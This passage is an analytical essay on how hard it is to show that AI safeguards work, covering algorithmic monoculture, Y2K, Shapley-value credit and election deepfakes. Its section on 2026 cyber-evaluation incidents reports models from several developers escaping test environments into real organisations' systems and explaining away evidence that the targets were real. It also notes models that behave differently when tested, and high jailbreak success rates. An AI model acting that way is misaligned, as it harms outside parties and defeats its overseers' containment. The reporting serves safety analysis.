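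Some attackers will also wait. Suppose 12 of them put off their attacks until the open-weight model is available, and then all succeed. The guardrails have only delayed the harm. But if software companies use the six months to repair half of the flaws those attackers planned to exploit, six attacks fail. Delay therefore helps most when defenders can use the time, and a developer can help them by giving them early access to the closed model. It helps less with dangers that take years to defend against.

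The relevant lag is the one in the particular ability. An open-weight model could trail by a year in general test scores and by only a month in writing convincing fraudulent emails, or the reverse. The calculation must also be repeated for each new ability. When an open-weight model catches up with last year's closed models, this year's closed models may already be able to do something more dangerous, and guardrails on them would still delay access to that ability.

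### How common measures can fail together

The argument so far favours getting every developer to adopt the same good safeguard. The main objection is that any flaw in that safeguard would then affect every developer. Computer scientists use the term algorithmic monoculture when many organisations rely on the same algorithm or component. "Monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field contains the same variety of potato.

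Suppose ten services each have a filter with a 1% chance of failing against a new kind of attack. They may all use the same filter, or they may use ten different filters that fail independently.

| | One common filter | Ten independent filters |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of services that fail | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 1% | 9.6% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1% | 1 in 100 billion billion |

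If harm is proportional to the number of services that fail, ten services sharing a common filter do as well on average as ten services with different filters. If an attacker needs help from only one service, for example to get instructions for a weapon, the common filter is safer, because ten different filters give the attacker ten chances to find a gap. The common filter is much worse when the danger comes from many services failing at once. An attack that disables one hospital's software is serious, but patients can go to another hospital unless the same attack works there too.

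Assuming equal 1% failure rates may understate how often the common filter would fail. A jailbreak that opens ten services is more useful to an attacker than one that opens a single service, so attackers will put more effort into finding it. But the ten companies can pool their money to test one filter, and a single repair fixes it in all ten services. Ten separately written filters may also be less independent than they look, because attacks often transfer between models and companies that train filters on similar examples are likely to miss similar attacks.

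### One testing firm and four developers

A shared supplier of safety tests had a failure like this in 2026. Irregular, a security company, tests how well unreleased AI models can carry out cyberattacks by asking them to find hidden information in a simulated company network. Developers lift some of the usual safeguards for these tests to learn what the model could do without them, so safety depends heavily on keeping the model inside the simulation. Some of Irregular's test environments were mistakenly connected to the internet, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used the connection to reach the systems of real organisations.

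The four companies depended on the same test environments because each had hired the same firm. They had not agreed to adopt a common measure. Other incidents that summer had different causes, though news coverage sometimes conflated them.

| Developer and incident | Did it involve Irregular? | How the developer learned of it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, access to Hugging Face | No | – | 21 July |
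| Anthropic, three incidents | Yes | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI, outside test | Yes | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI, British government test | No | From the UK AI Security Institute, 3 August | 4 August |
| Meta | Yes | From Irregular, late July | Early August |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Yes | Its own search, August | 9 September |
| Google, three breaches | Yes | From Irregular, late July | 18 September |

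One disclosure did lead another developer to check its records. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that this announcement prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. It began the review on 23 July, found three incidents by the next day, and told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models (OpenAI, 2026).

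OpenAI's announcement therefore helped to uncover a different fault at another organisation, and OpenAI soon received a warning in return. The announcement also helped organisations that had no part in the tests. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything. Another evaluator, METR (2026), had completed an initial scan of its own tests by the end of August and found no evidence of models attacking third parties.

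Public warnings came later than private ones. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular had informed the relevant developers by late July. In early August, Irregular would not tell Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, whether the fault had affected other clients. Google's breaches became public seven weeks after Anthropic's first disclosure. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the firm delayed its own account until its customers had commented, out of respect for their procedures. This is a normal courtesy to clients, but an evaluator that had not been told privately, and may have had the same fault, had to wait for the public account.

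The companies disagree about how much the incidents had in common. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, in which the name of a fictional company happened to match a real internet address. Anthropic describes three different scenarios in its first three incidents, and only one involved such a match. Both agree internet access was open by mistake. Irregular's explanation may fit the later disclosures by other companies, but Anthropic's incidents suggest the open connection was the more basic fault.

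Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that this makes the episode a problem of managing a supplier rather than of four laboratories losing control of four models. That seems right about the containment, but it leaves out the models' behaviour. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also blames its models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task, and their tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real. Several companies' models carried on into real systems under similar conditions, so besides sharing a supplier, the developers may share a weakness in how they train models.

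### Why nobody noticed sooner

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates the fourth incident to January. Anthropic missed it in its July review and found it only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. If somebody had noticed the January incident at the time and told Irregular, the firm could probably have prevented the later incidents at all four developers.

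Part of the explanation is that these incidents are rare. Irregular says they occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic traced its first three incidents to six runs out of 141,006. A reviewer who read a random 1% of those runs would have had only about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. The problem was also hard to spot within a run, because a model in a cyberattack test is meant to behave like an attacker, so ordinary monitoring software flags much of its intended behavior.

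Each developer also relied on something that it could not easily inspect. Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that customers may have no access to much of an evaluator's infrastructure. The column argues that a customer should be able to ask, months later, whether its tests ran on a configuration that has since proved faulty. With such records, once one customer discovered a problem, every other customer could quickly find out whether it had the same one.

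Four separate testing firms would not necessarily have caused less harm, because each might have made its own mistake. Anthropic also found various configuration errors in its internal test environments, though none had led to a breach of outside systems. With separate firms, one error would have been less likely to reach all four developers, but Irregular's repair would not have fixed the problem for all of them.

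The UK AI Security Institute's test offers a rough comparison. The Institute had deliberately given models internet access, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took actions outside the limits of the test. According to OpenAI, the Institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. At Irregular, some incidents went unnoticed for months. A tester with different monitoring caught the kind of activity that another had missed, which is the hoped-for benefit of diversity. But both tests lacked the same precaution, because neither the Institute's instructions nor Anthropic's prompts for the Irregular tests clearly told the models what they could and could not do on the internet.

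### Different methods above a common minimum

Developers can answer this objection by agreeing on a minimum result while using different methods to achieve it. For example, every testing firm might have to prove before each test that a model cannot reach the internet, but one firm could use separate hardware and another could block all outgoing traffic. The minimum improves the weakest system, and the different methods make it less likely that all the systems fail together.

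In the model of attackers, even a modest minimum standard can remove most of the risk, without requiring the weakest service to match the others or use the same filter. If nine services have cut the success rate to 1%, the tenth is still at 10%, and nine-tenths of attackers look for the weakest service, the risk is 9.2%. If a minimum standard forces the tenth service down to 2%, the average success rate falls to 1.1% and the risk falls to 1.9%.

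Two sets of rules written after the incidents take roughly this form. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices. By default, tests should run without internet access. Testers should check the configuration before each evaluation, confirm that the task is possible, and monitor the model in real time so they can stop a run that goes out of bounds. Some of these requirements can compensate when another fails. If a tester leaves a connection open by mistake, real-time monitoring may still reveal that the model is using it.

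The American government's guidance is less specific. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. They include checking that monitors work, strengthening containment before restarting an agent, and informing affected parties, the government and the public. The agencies expect new technical solutions to change how organisations carry out these practices, which leaves room for different methods. But because the practices are voluntary, they do not guarantee that the weakest tester will improve.

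A common minimum can still contain a common mistake, especially if it prescribes details. In the Irregular tests, Anthropic told its models in the prompts that they had no internet access. This probably seemed a sensible precaution, but it was false and gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic now wants testers to instruct models not to use the internet instead of telling them that they have no access. If an industry standard had required the old wording in 2025, every compliant tester would have had the same weakness. A standard that required testers to check whether models could reach the internet, but let them choose how, would have been more likely to expose the error.

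## Why successful prevention is hard to see

Even if every developer adopts an effective safeguard, there may be little evidence that it has helped anyone, for five reasons. Success is an absence of harm, the worst harms are rare anyway, better monitoring uncovers more incidents, companies keep data about attacks private, and AI models change while researchers are still studying the safeguard. These problems are separate, so even if every company published its data, catastrophes would still be too rare to show whether the safeguard prevents them.

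### Harm that leaves no record

Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium, and the person who asked closes the window. The developer has a record of the refusal, but there is no record of an attack because none happened. The person may have been planning a murder, or may have been a student, novelist or safety tester who wouldn't have harmed anybody.

The developer can therefore count its refusals exactly and still not know whether they prevented any harm. If it refuses a million such requests a year, its log will show the same total whether all of them come from curious people or one comes from a would-be murderer who then gives up. The filter has prevented an attack only in the second case.

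### How many quiet years it takes

Suppose the chance of a major AI-assisted biological attack is 2% a year without a guardrail, and that the guardrail, if it works, halves this to 1%. The chance of ten years without an attack is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, if the guardrail works, and 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, if it does nothing. An attack-free decade is therefore only 1.11 times as likely if the guardrail works. After such a decade, someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the guardrail works should raise that estimate to only 52.5%.

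After n quiet years the factor is (0.99 ÷ 0.98)ⁿ, which grows very slowly.

| Years without an attack | Chance if the guardrail works | Chance if it does nothing | Factor in favour of "it works" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 81.7% | 1.11 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 36.4% | 1.66 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 13.3% | 2.76 |
| 227 | 10.2% | 1.0% | 10 |

If a guardrail cuts the annual chance of an attack from 2% to 1%, it takes about 227 years without an attack for the evidence to favour "it works" over "it does nothing" by a factor of ten. The chance of a run that long is only about one in ten, even with the guardrail working. A single year with an attack would favour "it does nothing" by a factor of two, cancelling about 68 quiet years. Even a guardrail that removed the risk completely would need 114 quiet years to reach a factor of ten.

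Frequent harms are much easier to study. Suppose a payments company sees 20 AI-assisted frauds a month, and a safeguard would halve that number if it worked. If the frauds occur independently, a month with only ten frauds is about 21 times as likely if the safeguard works as if it has no effect. If a company sees 200 frauds a month and its safeguard cuts them by only a tenth, it would typically need a little over two months of data to reach a likelihood ratio of ten. The same applies to abusive images if a hotline receives hundreds of reports a month. In practice, victims report late and fraudsters change their methods, so investigators may need several months of data, and they still need a comparison to show that the safeguard caused the fall.

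Governments therefore have to make decisions about the rarest and worst harms without this kind of evidence. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI warned in July 2026 that by the time evidence is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma" and also warns that governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work.

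### How better monitoring can make a safeguard look bad

The number of recorded incidents is the number that happened multiplied by the share that were detected. Suppose 1,000 people a year use a company's model for fraud and the company detects 10% of them, so it records 100 cases. If it then installs a filter that cuts the true number to 600 and a better monitor that detects 30%, it will record 180 cases. Recorded cases will have risen by 80% even though fraud has fallen by 40%.

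In the same way, Anthropic's count of incidents in its cybersecurity tests rose when it found the January case it had missed, although its models had not become more dangerous. Counts based on news reports can also mislead. The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* quotes the 2026 safety report's finding that media-reported harmful incidents involving AI-generated content have risen substantially since 2021. Much of that rise is probably real, since the tools have become cheap and easy to use, but journalists have also become more interested in AI.

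New EU and California rules on reporting serious AI incidents will probably raise the number on record in their first few years, whatever happens to the true number. A company can correct for changes in its own monitoring by planting test cases. If its monitor catches 30 of 100 planted frauds and also records 180 real ones, the company can estimate that about 600 real frauds occurred. This works only if the planted frauds are about as hard to spot as real ones.

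### Private data and changing models

Sometimes the evidence exists but outsiders cannot see it. A developer may announce that it has closed 500 accounts for attempted cyberattacks without revealing how many attackers it caught late, or how many succeeded before it closed their accounts. It may have good reasons, such as keeping working attacks secret or protecting customers' information, but outsiders then cannot tell from the announcement whether the safeguard is effective.

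*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update to that year's report, cites an OECD study of 20 organisations that had described how they manage AI risks. Few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked their controls against real-world outcomes. The Australian government's summary of the update, *Second key update* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), adds that outsiders struggle to verify companies' safety commitments. Giving auditors confidential access to companies' data could solve part of this problem without publishing anything useful to attackers, but only if companies collect that data.

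Rapid change in AI models also makes it hard to isolate the effect of a safety measure. Suppose a filter halves the share of harmful requests that succeed, but while researchers are evaluating it, the developer releases a model that makes each success twice as damaging. Total harm stays the same, so the filter appears useless, although harm would have doubled without it. If the new model is instead better at recognising dangerous requests, researchers may credit the filter with an improvement that came from the model.

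Bengio and colleagues attribute the gaps in evidence partly to this pace, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions and to collect data on them systematically. Results may also become outdated, so a careful two-year study of a filter might be correct about a model that is no longer used. In September 2026 the UN panel reported that it was still unclear whether today's safeguards would work once AI agents could understand them and plan around them, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

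### What is known about safeguards in real use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews evidence published before December 2025, reports fairly encouraging test results for safeguards. It describes input and output filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, although some attacks defeat them. Almost all developers of leading models use adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and train it to resist. Many also combine several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses.

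Determined attackers still get past models' safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite a project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from members of the public. They also report that attackers who get ten tries at a prompt injection, an input designed to bypass those safeguards, succeed about half the time. Developers reported these figures about their own models.

An attacker's chance of getting past a safeguard depends heavily on the number of tries. If each try has the same independent chance of success, a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries means about a 7% chance per try. The safeguard will then stop a tester who tries once 93% of the time, but an attacker who tries fifty times will succeed about 97% of the time. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so a score from single attempts may greatly overstate the protection against persistent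 people.

Much less is known about results outside the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how well safeguards work across the many real uses of AI, and on the long-term effectiveness of safety measures that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted. It also finds that tests before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards. In one study, models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored similarly on standard tests to more reliable models. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, and may behave differently then.

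A test that finds no problem does not show that the risk is low, especially if the testers had little time or access. Bengio and colleagues also note a shortage of shared metrics for tracking how well safeguards perform over time.

### The preparedness paradox and the prevention paradox

When people prepare well for a disaster and little harm follows, others may conclude that the danger was never serious. This is the preparedness paradox. If a town builds a strong levee and stays dry through a severe storm, some people may later complain that the town wasted its money. The levee prevented the damage that would have shown them why the town needed it.

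The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described a different problem in 1981, which he called the prevention paradox. A measure can greatly benefit a population while offering very little to each person in it, because most cases of a disease often come from the many people at low risk. Suppose a million people each have a 0.1% risk of a heart attack and 10,000 others each have a 2% risk. The low-risk group will have about 1,000 heart attacks and the high-risk group about 200. A change in diet that halves the risk in the low-risk group prevents about 500 heart attacks, but only about 1 in 2,000 of the people who change their diet avoid one.

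In Rose's paradox, people may undervalue a measure because each person's share of the benefit is tiny, even if everyone agrees on the total. In the preparedness paradox, people misjudge the total because they no longer see the danger.

Rose's prevention paradox is that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person. This can apply to AI guardrails. Suppose a chatbot's guardrail cuts the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 2% to 1%, in a country of 50 million. It would save 100 lives a year on average, but reduce each resident's yearly risk of death by only two in a million. A chemist whose harmless question the chatbot refuses will notice the refusal much more than the protection. The paradox also applies to fraud prevention, where the average user gains little from each improvement.

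Rose's point about where cases come from applies less well to attackers. Many ordinary users may each add a little to the total of fraud or abusive images, so a measure that slightly discourages all of them could do a lot of good. But a weapons attack would probably come from a very small number of dangerous people, and a guardrail that discourages everyone but them would miss the main risk.

The preparedness paradox fits weapons guardrails best, because a successful guardrail would leave nothing to see. It fits fraud prevention poorly, because plenty of fraud continues and nobody is likely to conclude that the danger was imaginary. The paradox applies only if the danger was real and the preparations worked. A company cannot use it as evidence for either claim, because a year without incidents would also follow if there had been no danger. People faced the same uncertainty about AI fakes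 after the 2024 elections.

### The year 2000 computer problem

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Organisations spent the late 1990s rewriting software and replacing equipment that had faulty chips. Estimates of the cost differ widely. The Conversation puts it at around $300 billion, *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2017) at $500 billion, and The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) at nearly £400 billion (more than $600 billion at the time).

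Very little went wrong on 1 January. Umpleby reports that programme managers from governments and large companies met later that month and found that 80% of the failures were insignificant, 16% briefly interrupted a service and 4% caused significant interruptions. Repairs were one reason so little went wrong. Another was that organisations had shut down so much equipment that electricity use was reportedly a third of its normal level, so when some power equipment failed, other plants easily covered the loss. Eight weeks later, the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem published *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), subtitled "Crisis Averted".

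Sceptics of the Y2K repairs pointed to places that had done little. Britain had spent an estimated £20 billion over three years, and Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* reports that commentators soon cited Italy and Russia as having spent far less. Italy did not appoint a national coordinator until late 1998, and for several months he had no office, staff or budget. South Korea and many small businesses also prepared little and avoided serious problems. If those who prepared little did as well as those who made the repairs, the repairs would seem to have achieved nothing.

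That comparison has several weaknesses:

- Some of the unprepared had less to repair. Developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe depended less on computers, and The CFO adds that they were more used to coping when things went wrong.
- Some had made repairs that nobody had noticed. When Italy's coordinator began checking with key utilities, they told him the problem was already fixed. Umpleby's explanation is that multinational companies had been working with them without informing the government.
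- Others benefited from work done elsewhere. Software makers distributed corrections worldwide, and organisations that started early published what they had learned, so latecomers could replace only the vulnerable equipment.
- Some failures stayed hidden. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said there had been more problems abroad than the press reported because people were embarrassed to discuss them, according to Deseret News.

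Shared AI safety measures might produce spillovers like the repairs by multinationals and the free corrections. Because of such spillovers, what happens to those who did not prepare is a poor guide to what would have happened if nobody had prepared.

The sceptics still have a serious case. In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years later, Quiggin recalls arguing at the time that critical systems needed repair but that most organisations should wait and fix faults as they appeared. The consultancy Gartner had suggested that about 30% of failures would come before 2000. When 1999 passed without serious incidents, Quiggin and others correctly predicted that little would happen even in countries, businesses and schools that had done almost nothing to prepare. Umpleby, who thinks the danger was grave, also acknowledges that fewer embedded systems (chips built into other equipment) were vulnerable than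 experts had first feared.

Those who speak of a "hoax" and those who speak of a "triumph" both accept that some critical systems needed repair. They disagree about whether the rest of the spending was needed. The dispute has lasted because, as Quiggin points out, there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the size of the problem or on the costs and benefits of different responses. What people remember also depends on whether they were programmers finding faults in large organisations or small business owners paying the bill. Organisations could have published which faults they found and what each would have done, even though no bank would have left half its systems unrepaired as an experiment. The most reasonable conclusion is that repairs to critical systems prevented substantial harm and that some of the other spending was unnecessary, though nobody can now say how much.

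### Could anyone disprove an invisible benefit?

A company that claims its guardrails have an invisible benefit can be suspiciously hard to argue with. If harm falls, it can say the guardrails are working. If recorded harm rises, it can say its monitoring has improved. If nothing happens, it can appeal to the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention makes the original threat look exaggerated. Since no result would count against the guardrails, the company could claim any benefit it liked.

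This is a decisive objection to a claim made in that way. Evidence can support a claim only if different evidence would have weakened it. But a guardrail that really reduces harm should have effects that people can check, even when they cannot see the harm it prevented:

- Attackers of equal skill should get less dangerous help from a protected system than from a similar unprotected one.
- Some of the attempts that the guardrail blocks should come from people with serious plans. If reviewers study 1,000 refusals and find only students and novelists, the benefit is probably small.
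- Harm should rise when a company withdraws the guardrail or a jailbreak disables it, and fall again after a repair.

Any of these predictions could turn out to be false. Suppose a fraud filter breaks down for a week, and weekly frauds rise from 50 to 90, then fall to 55 after the repair. That would be much better evidence that the filter works than a year with few frauds. If weekly frauds had stayed at about 50 throughout, that would suggest the filter was preventing little fraud.

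Spillovers can hide the difference between protected and unprotected systems, as they did in 2000, and displacement can exaggerate it. A company can make its claim of successful prevention easier to test by stating beforehand which results would count against the claim and by measuring how much its monitors miss.

Successful prevention is hardest to see for catastrophic harms. If removing a safeguard for a year raises the chance of an attack from 1% to 2%, there will probably be no attack that year either way. Investigators can still compare systems and examine blocked attempts, but for harms this rare they must rely mostly on indirect indicators, such as how long experts take to break the safeguard.

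## Who can claim credit for harm that did not happen

When a feared harm does not happen, people tend to confuse two questions. The first is whether the shared safety measures prevented it, since it might not have happened even without them. The second is how to divide the credit among the companies, governments and standards bodies that contributed. A company that announces its part in a safe year is often claiming credit before anyone has shown that the measures prevented any harm.

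### Why "would it have happened without you?" fails

Lawyers often test whether one party's action caused an outcome by asking whether the outcome would have happened without it. This test works when a single action made the difference, but it fails when several parties act together.

Suppose a criminal wants help with an attack that would cost its victims $90 million. Three developers each have a model that could help him. All three models refuse, and he gives up. If any one of them had helped, the attack would have gone ahead. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that without its model's refusal, the victims would have lost $90 million. The three claims add up to $270 million, three times the loss at stake.

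Now suppose that he discusses his plan with all three models, and each developer reports him to the police. Any one report would have been enough for the police to arrest him, so if one developer had not reported him, the other two reports would still have stopped him. By the same test, each developer contributed nothing, although the victims would have lost $90 million if none of the three had reported him.

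Someone could correct the claims about the refusals by dividing each by three, but there is nothing to scale up for the reports.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a better rule in 1953. Imagine the parties joining one at a time, and credit each with whatever it adds when it joins. Do this for every possible order of joining and take the average. If v(S) is the loss that a group S would avert by itself, party i's Shapley value is the average, over all orders, of

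v(those already present plus i) − v(those already present).

Three developers can join in six orders, and each developer comes first in two of them and last in two. When all three refusals are necessary, the first two developers to join add nothing and the last adds 90, so each developer's share is (2 × 90) ÷ 6 = 30. When any one report is enough, the first to join adds 90 and the others add nothing, so each share is again 30. The shares add up to 90 in both cases.

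The rule is more informative when the parties play different roles. Suppose a standards body develops a method for spotting this kind of plan, and either of two developers, A and B, can use it to identify the criminal and report him. Catching him requires both the method and at least one developer to use it.

| Order of joining | Body adds | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body, A, B | 0 | 90 | 0 |
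| Body, B, A | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| A, body, B | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, body | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| B, body, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, body | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **60** | **15** | **15** |

The body gets 60 because nothing works without it, and each developer gets 15 because the other could have taken its place. The but-for test would give the body 90 and the developers nothing. That happens to add up to the right total, but it doesn't account for the developers' joint contribution, since the method would have caught nobody if neither had used it.

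Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total. Parties that add the same amount to every group must get equal shares, and a party that never adds anything must get nothing. If the same parties work on two separate problems, each party's credit for the two combined must equal the sum of its credits for each.

### What the calculation cannot settle

To calculate Shapley values, an investigator must know what every possible grouping of the parties would have achieved. Three parties can form seven groupings and 27 can form more than 134 million, but only one grouping actually took part, so the results of all the others are counterfactual. A dispute over a single counterfactual can change the shares completely. For example, if each developer would have invented the method by itself, the body's share falls from 60 to zero and each developer's rises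 to 45.

The shares also depend on who counts as a separate party. Suppose any one of three developers could have stopped the attack, and one of them splits into two companies that could each have stopped it. Each of the four companies then gets 22.5, so the two halves together get 45 instead of 30 for the same work.

Equal shares can also hide how much would be lost if one developer dropped a safeguard. Each developer gets 30 for its refusal and 30 for its report, but the victims lose everything if one developer stops refusing and nothing if one stops reporting. The Shapley value is therefore a sensible way to divide a reward, but a poor guide to which safeguards a government most needs to keep.

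Above all, a fair division of credit assumes, but does not prove, that somebody averted the loss of 90. If the criminal would have backed out anyway, no grouping averted anything, and there is no credit to divide.

### The 2024 election accord

The largest dispute of this kind concerns the 2024 elections, when more than 40 countries voted and many people feared widespread AI-generated fakes. On 16 February, technology companies announced a voluntary agreement at a security conference in Munich. PBS News' *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) reports that eight companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, were behind the announcement and that twelve others, including X, were joining them.

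The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing fake audio, video and images of candidates or election officials, and false information about how to vote. Its eight commitments, which ran "through 2024", include assessing models for risks, looking for fakes on the companies' own platforms, sharing good practice and telling the public what the companies had done. The wording is cautious. Signatories promised to work toward labelling AI content "as appropriate" and to explore "pathways" for sharing tools and signals, which a company could do without ever stopping a fake.

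A year later the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, reviewed what the signatories, by then 27, said they had done. Companies could report by answering a letter from Senator Mark Warner, posting on the accord's website, or responding to the Center's own request. According to the Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 85% gave Warner some information, but fewer than half used either of the other two. Across the three, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments. Some answers were specific, such as Google's statement that it had contributed €25 million to a fund for fact-checkers. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no particular action.

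The Center accepted all these reports as true because it had no way to check them. The accord had no agreed measures of progress and no auditor. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, called the commitments an admirable start but noted that they lacked concrete benchmarks. The review therefore shows which companies described their work but provides little evidence of how many fakes that work prevented.

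Meta, one of the accord's signatories, claimed success. In *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during major elections. Meta's image generator also rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of five leading American politicians in the month before the US vote. Clegg concluded that Meta's "existing policies and processes" had been sufficient. If that is right, much of the credit belongs to rules that Meta would have had without the accord.

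### Four explanations for the missing deepfakes

Researchers broadly agree that AI fakes had little visible effect in 2024, but they disagree about why. The four main explanations lead to different predictions, although more than one can be true.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Safeguards worked | Tools usually refuse to make fakes, and harm grows when companies relax their rules |
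| Little unmet demand for falsehoods | Extra AI content changes few votes, even when it is easy to make |
| Older methods were cheap enough | False stories stay common, and most of them involve no AI |
| Fakes went undetected | Closer searches find many more fakes, and some of them affected voters |

The case for safeguards rests mainly on refusals. Meta's 590,000 refusals include every blocked request for a picture of those politicians, and some of those requests were probably jokes. Fakes were easier to get from other tools. *Fake Image Factories*, by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that leading image generators produced election disinformation in 41% of cases in 2024 tests. The tools included ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator, both from companies that signed the accord. So someone who wanted a fake could often get one by trying again or using another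 tool.

Clegg's own account also contains evidence of displacement. American intelligence agencies linked fictitious videos about the US election to Russia. These videos appeared on Telegram and on X, which had signed the same accord as Meta, instead of on Meta's platforms. Voters benefited only to the extent that fewer people saw the videos, though the outcome may still be a success for Meta, as Clegg presents it.

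There is stronger evidence that older methods were cheap enough. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database. In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody was trying to deceive. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making similar content without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most.

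Their best example is a recorded phone call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and told people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. A human impersonator could have recorded it, and the regulator fined the man responsible $6 million under rules that already applied to such calls. One American count found seven times as many "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, as AI fakes. Politicians could also spread false claims without fakes of either kind. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, points to Donald Trump's repeated false claim that illegal immigrants were being brought into the country to vote. Polls in October found that more than half of Americans were worried about noncitizens voting.

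Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about demand is that people mostly believe false stories that fit their existing views, and that people in a polarised country already have plenty of these. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, add evidence that voters are hard to persuade. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections. In another experiment, removing political adverts from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election had no detectable effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. A few fakes would probably have little effect on votes either.

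Poor detection is the hardest explanation to rule out. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges that its database of 78 cases may have many gaps, and another list has 133 entries. Simon and Altay cite a count of 16 viral AI fakes in Britain's general election, but that count leaves out any that spread in private messages or that nobody recognised. They reply that if AI content had swayed voters in large numbers, the effect would have shown up somewhere, for example as a gap between polls and results. That is a good argument against a large effect but, as they accept, it doesn't rule out subtle ones, which could still decide a very close election.

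### What later elections add

An election with weaker safeguards and far more AI content would help test these explanations. The American midterms of November 2026 came fairly close. The accord's term had ended, and companies had relaxed some of their rules. AI video of public figures had once been off-limits, but Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reported that platforms were making it normal.

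The Brennan Center tested AI tools between February and August 2026 and again in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that every image, video or audio tool the center tested produced convincing fakes. By October, Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta's chatbot made a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT had become stricter and answered such requests with cartoons. All three companies had signed the 2024 accord, so these differing changes look more like separate decisions than the effect of a common promise. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) likewise describes a separate plan for each developer.

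In one of the Center's tests, testers asked a tool from Runway, a video and image company, for a picture of someone tampering with postal ballots. The tool replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. The testers then gave the picture to Gemini, which put the ballots back, so Runway's precaution achieved nothing. If Gemini had refused and no other tool had been available, both companies' safeguards would have been necessary, and each company could have claimed sole credit for preventing the fake.

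Campaigns used far more AI in the 2026 US midterms than before. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made adverts in the whole 2024 cycle. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reports that by 11 October 2026 the project had found 220 such adverts, costing $137 million, and that only 27% carried an AI label. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) gives a final estimate of at least $187 million. More than 90% of that money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, and political analysts saw no memorable effect on voters.

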